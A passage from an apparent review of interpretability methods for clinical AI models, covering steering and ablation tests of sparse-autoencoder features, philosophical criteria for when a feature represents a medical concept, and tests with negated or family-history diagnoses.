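| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 0.321 | +0.001 | +0.033 |
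| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The evidence that the direction affects the answer is good in the Qwen family. Pushing along the direction raises the probability by 0.04 to 0.08, with confidence intervals well above zero, and pushing the opposite way lowers it. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the concept centers are almost perpendicular to the output directions, and adding the output directions did not reproduce the effect.

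The Gemma results are much weaker, with increases of 0.001 to 0.019. For both of the general 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the confidence interval includes zero, and in MedGemma-4B-it and Gemma-3-27B-it nothing remains after subtracting the effect of the random directions. The paper's conclusion that all eleven models causally use the concept centers is therefore too strong. But the small increases are also weak evidence that Gemma models don't use them, because the highest strength the researchers tried, 100, may have been too low. All six Gemma models did best at that strength, and activations in Gemma models can be far larger than in Qwen models. In a later experiment, the typical difference between chapters was a vector of length 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

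The last column can also make a direction look useful when it had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, the concept center raised the probability by 0.001 and the random directions lowered it by 0.032, so the difference is +0.033. A direction built from real differences between notes may lower the probability less than a random one merely because it resembles the variation the model normally encounters. The direction for a wrong chapter is a fairer baseline because it is built the same way, but the paper's numerical results for this task mainly cover the random directions.

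The prompt contains the same mismatch between chapter names and code ranges, which is another reason for caution. For a patient with pneumonia, the option named "respiratory system" and the option with the respiratory codes have different letters. Some of the increase could come from the model resolving this conflict in favour of the letter that the researchers count as correct.

### What the steering results say about single features

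None of these experiments tests the feature with the best AUROC on its own. It is one of many features in a concept center, so the effect could remain without it. A direct test would add only that feature's direction, or set the feature to zero and check whether the probability of the correct letter falls.

The choice of direction matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the concept center with the plain difference between average activations inside and outside the chapter. At one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, a push of 30 along the concept center raised the probability by 0.038, while the same push along the plain difference lowered it by 0.005. They suggest, without testing this, that the plain difference includes components that correlate with the chapter but play no part in the computation. If so, relying on it would be the same mistake as giving feature A credit for B.

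Steering did not work best at the layers where the chapter was easiest to read. In the Qwen models, the best steering layers were about 60% to 85% of the way through the network, while the best feature's AUROC hardly changed with depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, changing the steering strength moved the probability by 0.022 around the layers with the highest AUROC and by 0.283 at earlier layers that were almost as readable. The paper is inconsistent about this model, since it reports the AUROC at layer 23 as the "selected peak layer" and also steers there. The largest gain at any layer was about 0.07, so at least three quarters of the 0.283 range must come from steering that made the answer worse.

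The medical model II-Medical-8B evidently encoded the chapters but hardly used that information for this task without steering. Its activations separated the chapters clearly, but it gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and got 6.2% right, close to the 5.9% expected by chance. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, compared with an increase of 0.016 for random directions, so the information could affect the answer when the steering was strong enough.

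Steering also had a small effect on free text. The researchers applied the push at every token while three models wrote a diagnosis for 1,624 notes. The share of correct chapters rose by 1.1 percentage points in Qwen3-8B-Base (p = 0.047), 2.3 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base (p = 0.001) and 1.2 in Gemma-3-4B-it (p = 0.080). In Qwen3-8B-Base, 74 answers changed, for a net gain of about 18 notes. In all three models, random directions did worse than the correct chapter's direction, and wrong chapters' directions did worst.

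In all these experiments the researchers supply the correct chapter, so the gains don't show that steering makes a model better at finding an unknown diagnosis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a hospital often knows which department a patient is in and could steer the model accordingly, but the hospital could also put the department in the prompt. In a separate test on ten models, telling the model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points and moved the activations towards the correct concept center. This doesn't show that the movement caused the improvement, because the prompt could have produced both.

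The same problem affects the test with clinicians. Two raters compared pairs of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to orthopaedic questions. They preferred the answer with the stronger concept center in 56% of all pairs, which is compatible with chance, but in 76% of the quarter of pairs that differed most. The preferred answers may have had stronger activations only because they had more orthopaedic content.

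### Ablations in the ECG study

Duan and colleagues do test single features, with left bundle branch block, wide QRS, age and death within a year as targets. For each target, they train a linear classifier on the average activation at layer 6 and find the feature that contributes most to the classifier's output. They then reduce that feature step by step to zero in 80 ECGs that the classifier confidently marks as positive, and record the change.

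Ablating the feature lowered the model's log-odds by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for wide QRS, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death. A fall of 0.62 would lower a predicted probability of 95% to about 91%. Ablating a random feature of similar frequency and size, or a feature for atrial fibrillation, did not change the output.

The output comes from a classifier that the researchers added afterwards, so the result shows that this classifier depends on the feature. The researchers describe the features as "functional units of the model's representation", but they discarded the ECG model's own output stages, and layer 6 is its last layer, so no later part of the model remains that could use the feature.

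Even this much follows almost entirely from how they chose the features. The classifier computes $w\cdot\bar x+b$, where $\bar x$ is the average activation. If $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average value over the recording, ablation changes the output by

$$-\bar z_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

The researchers picked the feature with the largest contribution to this output, so removing it had to lower the output. The steady fall in the output as they reduced the feature also follows from the formula. They chose the atrial fibrillation feature because it was perpendicular to the classifier's weights, which makes $w\cdot d_i$ zero and guarantees that changing the feature has no effect on the output.

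The sizes of the falls are still informative because hospitals may well use such a model with a simple classifier on top, and for that combination the experiment measures how much one feature contributes to a prediction. To test whether the ECG model itself uses a feature, the researchers could ablate it at an earlier layer and measure the effect on the signal that the model learned to reconstruct in training. *Mammo-SAE* came closer to this by passing edited activations to the model's own classifier, though it changed groups of features rather than single ones.

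### An inconclusive test in health records

The health-record model of Sainsbury and colleagues generates a patient's future events, so its own output is available for testing. They chose the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, on the INR, a blood test that rises when blood clots more slowly. The model had reproduced this effect better than any other laboratory effect they examined. They selected features that respond to high INR results, reduced or removed them, and generated new futures for 200 patients. If the model uses these features to link the drug to the test, the effect of warfarin should shrink, which gives a negative number in the table:

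| Experiment | INR features | Average of random sets | Range of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, activation replaced by reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, only the features' contribution removed | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, only the features' contribution removed | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, stronger fivefold reduction | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

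All four effects are within the range for random sets of the same number of features, and Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive but not significant. They say one experiment went against expectation and mark the second row as "opposite". By their own definition, though, the unexpected result is the first one, where the effect of warfarin grew, and the second is opposite only to the average random set.

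The fivefold reduction produced the largest change but is hard to interpret. The original effect of warfarin was about 0.052, so removing it completely should give a change of about −0.052. The random sets produced a change that large on average, and the INR features produced one almost three times as large. At this strength, the intervention probably disrupts the model's predictions in general.

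The experiment also was unlikely to give a clear result, because it compared the chosen features with 10 to 20 random sets. Even if the chosen features had a larger effect than every random set, the p-value could be no lower than 0.09 with 10 sets or 0.05 with 20. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model uses these features.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more positive result for another model trained on hospital records. The study uses activation patching, which replaces a feature's value with its value from another input. Patching features in earlier layers measurably changed features for clinical syndromes in later layers. This is evidence that the model builds some features from others, but it does not show that those features affect the model's predictions.

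### Limits of interventions

Interventions can produce activations that no real patient's note would. If a note describes severe heart failure and a researcher sets the heart failure feature to zero, the other features still reflect breathlessness, fluid and diuretics. The output may then change because this combination is unusual. Mean ablation, which sets the feature to its average value, doesn't always help, because the average may also be unrealistic. A feature that is 10 in a tenth of notes and zero in the rest has an average of 1, which never occurs in any note.

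Backup pathways can make an ablation test miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose the model's risk score equals the larger of features A and B, and both have the same value on a given input. Ablating either one leaves the score unchanged, so two separate tests would suggest that the model uses neither. Ablating both changes the score. If a concept is split over twenty features, a researcher would have to find and ablate most of them, and later layers might still recover the information from the rest of the activation. A null result for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept.

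Any large enough push will change the output, whatever its direction represents. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering at one layer towards the correct chapter raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.009 at a strength of 10, but lowered it by 0.053 at 30 and by 0.353 at 100. Gradients are also unreliable for large pushes. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effect of steering well up to a feature's highest observed value, but at five times that value the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Researchers can guard against these problems by keeping pushes within the range that occurs in real patients and comparing them with equally large pushes towards other diseases.

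A feature that passes all these tests may still not track the disease. If an X-ray model detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from the presence of a chest drain, ablating its drain feature will lower the predicted probability of pneumothorax, and steering along that feature will raise it.

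## When a predictive feature counts as representing a concept

A feature that responds to chest drains can predict pneumothorax in new patients and affect the model's output, yet it does not represent pneumothorax. To show that a feature represents a clinical concept, a researcher needs an argument with four premises:

1. The feature predicts the clinical label in new patients.
2. The label records the concept.
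3. Nothing simpler than the concept explains the prediction.
4. The model treats the feature as information about the concept.

According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), if a probe performs well, "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". This is a weaker claim than saying that the model represents the concept. The drain feature easily meets the weaker standard, since a drain is highly relevant to whether a lung has collapsed.

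### What would defeat each premise

The premise that a feature predicts the concept in new patients fails if the feature was selected by chance, if the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, or if the feature works at only one hospital. An AUROC on held-out patients can test this premise but none of the others.

A diagnosis label stops tracking the clinical concept when a coder copies the diagnosis from an earlier stay or adds it for billing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that training any probe requires knowing the ground truth. A researcher can compute the true position in a board game from the moves, but has only the written record for a hospital patient.

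A feature might predict a condition because it tracks something simpler, such as a treatment, a single word or a broader condition. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to test for a simpler explanation that a researcher already suspects, by measuring how much a representation adds to a baseline. Suppose a probe given only whether a note contains the word "pneumonia" has a cross-entropy of 0.20 nats, and a probe also given the feature has 0.19. The feature then adds almost nothing to what the word already predicts. The baseline needs to be chosen with care, because even a perfect pneumonia feature would add little to the doctor's written diagnosis.

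The last premise is false if the feature has no effect on the output, but it can also be false if the effect doesn't fit the concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment on a model that plays a board game. Researchers trained a probe to read whether there was a black tile on a given square, then changed the activations to indicate a white one. The model's next moves suited a white tile better than a black one. If the moves had only become worse, the experiment would have been much weaker evidence that the model represented that tile.

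### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns these ideas into three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

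She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. She draws on philosophers such as Nicholas Shea, who explains representation in terms of internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact to perform a task.

A probe tests the information criterion. If $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the label and $L$ the probe's expected cross-entropy, the information $I(Z;h)$ that the activations $h$ carry about the label $Z$ is at least

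$$I(Z;h)\ \ge\ H(Z)-L$$

In the earlier worked example, 10% of notes had the diagnosis, so the label's entropy was 0.325 nats. The one-feature probe had a cross-entropy of 0.208 nats, so the feature carried at least 0.117 nats of information about the label.

To show that a model uses information, Harding requires an intervention that removes the information and leaves everything else alone. The output must then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the result is 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has disturbed something else.

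Wu and colleagues apply a similar standard to their coding model. After ablating a feature, they divide the fall in the probability of the most likely code by the total change in all the other codes. For example, ablating a depression feature should lower the probability of depressive disorders and barely affect that of postoperative wound infection. Their method, which ablates features at the words that the model's attention mechanism highlights, had a better ratio than all the alternatives they tried. This is good evidence that the effects are specific to a diagnosis, but a feature that represents only the word "depression" could pass the same test.

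Harding's full standard requires more than ablating one feature. The intervention has to reduce information about the concept for every plausible way later layers could read it, so ablating one of several features that share the concept is not enough. It also has to preserve information about other properties, which is difficult when feature directions overlap. She treats the standard as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees.

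### An objection to the misrepresentation criterion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps information and use as criteria for representation but drops misrepresentation. On his account, a state represents a thing if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. He considers these four criteria jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether all are necessary.

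Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants it to explain a system's failures, just as correct representation helps explain its successes. Yetman replies with the example of a map of Toronto. A driver who systematically misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost, and a map that is wrong about every street except the highways will work fine for a driver who stays on them. So the map's accuracy or error explains the driver's success or failure only once we know how the driver uses the map.

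This is a good objection to explaining failures by errors alone. But the map with the wrong streets still misrepresents the real ones, so the example works only if a representation can be wrong. At most, it shows that a researcher does not have to find an error before calling something a representation.

For clinical features, the possibility of error also matters because it helps determine what a feature represents. Firing on the phrase "no evidence of pneumonia" is a mistake if the feature represents the diagnosis, but not if it represents the topic of pneumonia.

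Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain any trip across the city. Yetman's notion is more useful for a general theory, but a claim limited to one task is safer in a hospital. A feature that affects which codes a model assigns still needs a new test before anyone relies on it when the model drafts letters to patients.

### Whether use is necessary

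An auditor who asks why a model recommended antibiotics needs to count a feature as representing a concept only if the model uses it, because an unused feature can't be part of the explanation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that probing alone gives an upper bound on the relevant information a model *could* use.

A cardiologist searching an ECG model for an early sign of heart failure can use a feature as a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease, if it predicts heart failure in new patients at several hospitals. This holds regardless of how or whether the model uses the feature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite work that similarly uses features of text to generate hypotheses about what predicts a label.

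Some philosophers would let the cardiologist say that the feature represents heart failure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that bases representation on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If carrying information were enough for representation, a layer would represent every diagnosis that a reader could work out from the note, even if the model had learned nothing about medicine.

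A single feature is a more demanding case because one number can't preserve everything in a note, but it will still carry information about many things besides the disease. Yetman notes that his map carries information about the ink available where it was printed but doesn't represent the ink, because nothing he does with the map depends on that information. An ECG feature may likewise carry information about the recording machine.

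The cardiologist can call the feature a marker of heart failure in these recordings with little risk, because that claim is about the data and the first three premises support it. An auditor's claim is about the model, so it also needs the fourth premise.

### When the feature and the label disagree

AUROC treats every label as correct, so it counts each disagreement between feature and label against the feature. In the worked example, the feature fired on 45 notes without the diagnosis code and did not fire on 30 notes with it. In each of these 75 cases, the feature may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the feature may represent something other than what the researcher thinks.

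A chart review could tell them apart:

1. Two clinicians read the full chart for each of the 75 patients without seeing the code or the feature's value. They decide, by criteria fixed in advance, whether the patient had the disease during that stay.
2. They record separately what the discharge note contains. If the evidence appears only in a scan that the note doesn't mention, the model never received it.
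3. The researchers then reveal the codes and feature values, and look for patterns in the notes where the chart and the feature still disagree.

The results might look like this (the numbers are hypothetical):

| Finding | Feature fires, no code (45) | Code, feature silent (30) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart contradicts the code | 20 | 10 | The label is wrong |
| The code is right and the notes share a pattern | 15, where doctors considered the disease and ruled it out | 12, which all describe one subtype | The feature means something else |
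| The code is right and there is no pattern | 10 | 8 | The feature is wrong |

With the codes corrected, 110 patients have the disease and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 25 of the other 890, so its AUROC rises from 0.825 to 0.895. This improvement is misleading because clinicians who review only the disagreements never see cases where the feature and the code are both wrong. They should therefore also read a random sample of the agreements. If 2% of the 855 notes with neither a code nor a firing feature belonged to patients with the disease, the feature would have missed 17 more patients, and its AUROC would be only 0.84.

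A pattern in the disagreements doesn't always show which explanation is right. Suppose a feature fires on pneumonia and also on fluid in the lungs from heart failure. It could represent pneumonia and misfire on the patients with fluid, or it could represent "pneumonia or fluid" and fire correctly on both groups. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Counting firings can't solve it, because both interpretations fit the same counts.

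Harding's account can help determine what the feature represents by examining how the rest of the model uses it. On her view, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. If the model recommends antibiotics whenever the feature fires, it is treating fluid as pneumonia. Her test is to correct the feature in cases where the model fails. If switching it off in a patient with heart failure turns a wrong recommendation into a right one, and changes nothing else, the feature misrepresented that patient's condition. If the model instead combines the feature with others to decide between pneumonia and fluid, the broader meaning fits better.

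The misrepresentation criterion therefore depends on how the model uses a feature, because correlation alone doesn't determine when the feature is wrong. A feature that is inactive for pneumonia patients and active for everyone else carries as much information about pneumonia as one that does the reverse. Whether either feature is wrong about a patient depends on whether the model uses its activation as evidence for or against pneumonia.

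### Negation, family history and illness without a name

Chart reviews are slow, and a researcher can learn a good deal beforehand from minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in one respect. Three kinds of feature could all look like a "pneumonia feature" on ordinary notes. A word detector responds to the word, a topic detector to any discussion of the illness, and a diagnosis detector only when the patient has pneumonia now. They should respond differently to these texts:

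| Text | Word detector | Topic detector | Diagnosis detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" as the current diagnosis | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "No evidence of pneumonia" | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Mother had pneumonia" | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Pneumonia in 2015" | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Fever, productive cough, new consolidation in the right lower lobe" | Silent | Fires | Fires |

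AUROC may barely distinguish a feature that detects the word "pneumonia" from one that represents the diagnosis. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have pneumonia as a diagnosis, and all 100 contain the word. Another 150 notes contain the word because doctors rule the illness out or record it as past or in a relative. The word detector then has an AUROC of 0.917 across all 1,000 notes, but 0.5 among the 250 that contain the word.

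The test sentences should appear in full notes that are otherwise identical. Most of the features that Vaidyanathan and colleagues selected don't fire on the bare name of a diagnosis, so a feature's failure to fire on a short phrase is little evidence about whether it represents the concept. The sentence describing a past illness also has to suit the disease. A case of pneumonia from 2015 is over, but a patient who developed heart failure in 2015 probably still has it.

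Word order matters in models that read from left to right. In "no evidence of pneumonia", the negation comes first, so the activation at "pneumonia" can already reflect it. In "pneumonia was ruled out", the model has not seen the negation when it processes "pneumonia", so even an ideal diagnosis detector might fire there. If the researcher takes the maximum activation over tokens, the detector will look like a topic detector. The test should include both orders and also measure the feature's activation at the end of the sentence.

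A model could also handle all five texts correctly without a diagnosis detector. It might use one feature for pneumonia, another for negation, and some way of linking them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes research on how language models bind a person to an attribute, such as Greg to living in Italy. Linking pneumonia to the mother instead of the patient is the same kind of problem.

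Pooling can lose the information about which condition a negation applies to. Suppose one note confirms pneumonia and rules out a stroke, and another does the opposite. Features for pneumonia, stroke and negation could have the same maximum values in both notes, so no probe on those three values could tell the two patients apart. A failed test could therefore result from the choice of features and pooling, and wouldn't show that the model can't represent the difference.

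Researchers can also use minimal pairs to intervene on the model. They could record the feature's value on the note with "no evidence of pneumonia", substitute it when the model processes the matching note with pneumonia, and see whether the model's answer changes. Harding warns that such swaps assume the model correctly represents the note that supplied the value, which may itself be in doubt.

### Published tests and clinician review

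The evidence for the clinical features discussed so far includes no test on negated or past diagnoses. No text in the specificity test by Vaidyanathan and colleagues isolates a negation or a family history.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes that other researchers had trained on general language models to tell true statements from false ones. The original training data had sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. On a dataset of common facts, adding negations cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. These probes date from 2023 and did not use sparse features, and researchers have since looked for directions that work better on negated sentences. But the same problem could easily arise with hospital notes, because a dataset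 can't show which of several properties a probe has found unless it includes cases where those properties differ.

Some clinical systems handle negation in the labels instead. *ShifaMind* (2026) trains a model to assign codes through named clinical concepts, and uses NegEx, a rule-based method for spotting negated findings, to decide which concepts a note supports. Such labels would make a one-feature probe more informative, because a word detector would score lower for firing on negated mentions. But the rules make mistakes, and negation rules alone don't identify when an illness is a relative's rather than the patient's.

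*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) gives two suggestive examples, from a medical search system, of how features respond when an illness is described without its name. The first query was about which laboratory tests newborns on retinoid drugs need, and how often. Features described as "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" all favoured a passage that mentions these subjects without answering the question over a passage that gives an actual schedule of blood tests. In the second example, a "kidney stones" feature had a value of 0.486 on a passage about "urolithiasis", the technical name, and only 0.340 on a less relevant passage that uses the everyday name. The feature seems to follow meaning in this case, although the full urolithiasis passage may also contain the everyday name.

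Clinicians' judgements of feature descriptions would help, but they are scarce, partly because of the cost. Wu and colleagues chose automated measures for that reason, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* uses a language model to write the clinical labels. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider machine-written descriptions a source of error and rely on diagnosis codes instead. Their two raters, an orthopaedic resident and a medical student, made 228 comparisons of the model's answers but did not compare its features.

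In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They report that some features matched clinical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, in both automated and human evaluations. One of the automated tests checks how well a feature's description predicts which passages activate it.

The result of a test like this depends on which passages it uses. If the passages that don't activate the feature are about unrelated subjects, the description "pneumonia" will predict activations about equally well whether the feature detects the word, the topic or the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw only the feature's strongest examples couldn't tell which of the three it detects either. They would also need to see passages that rule out pneumonia or mention a past case or a relative's case, including passages that don't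 activate the feature.
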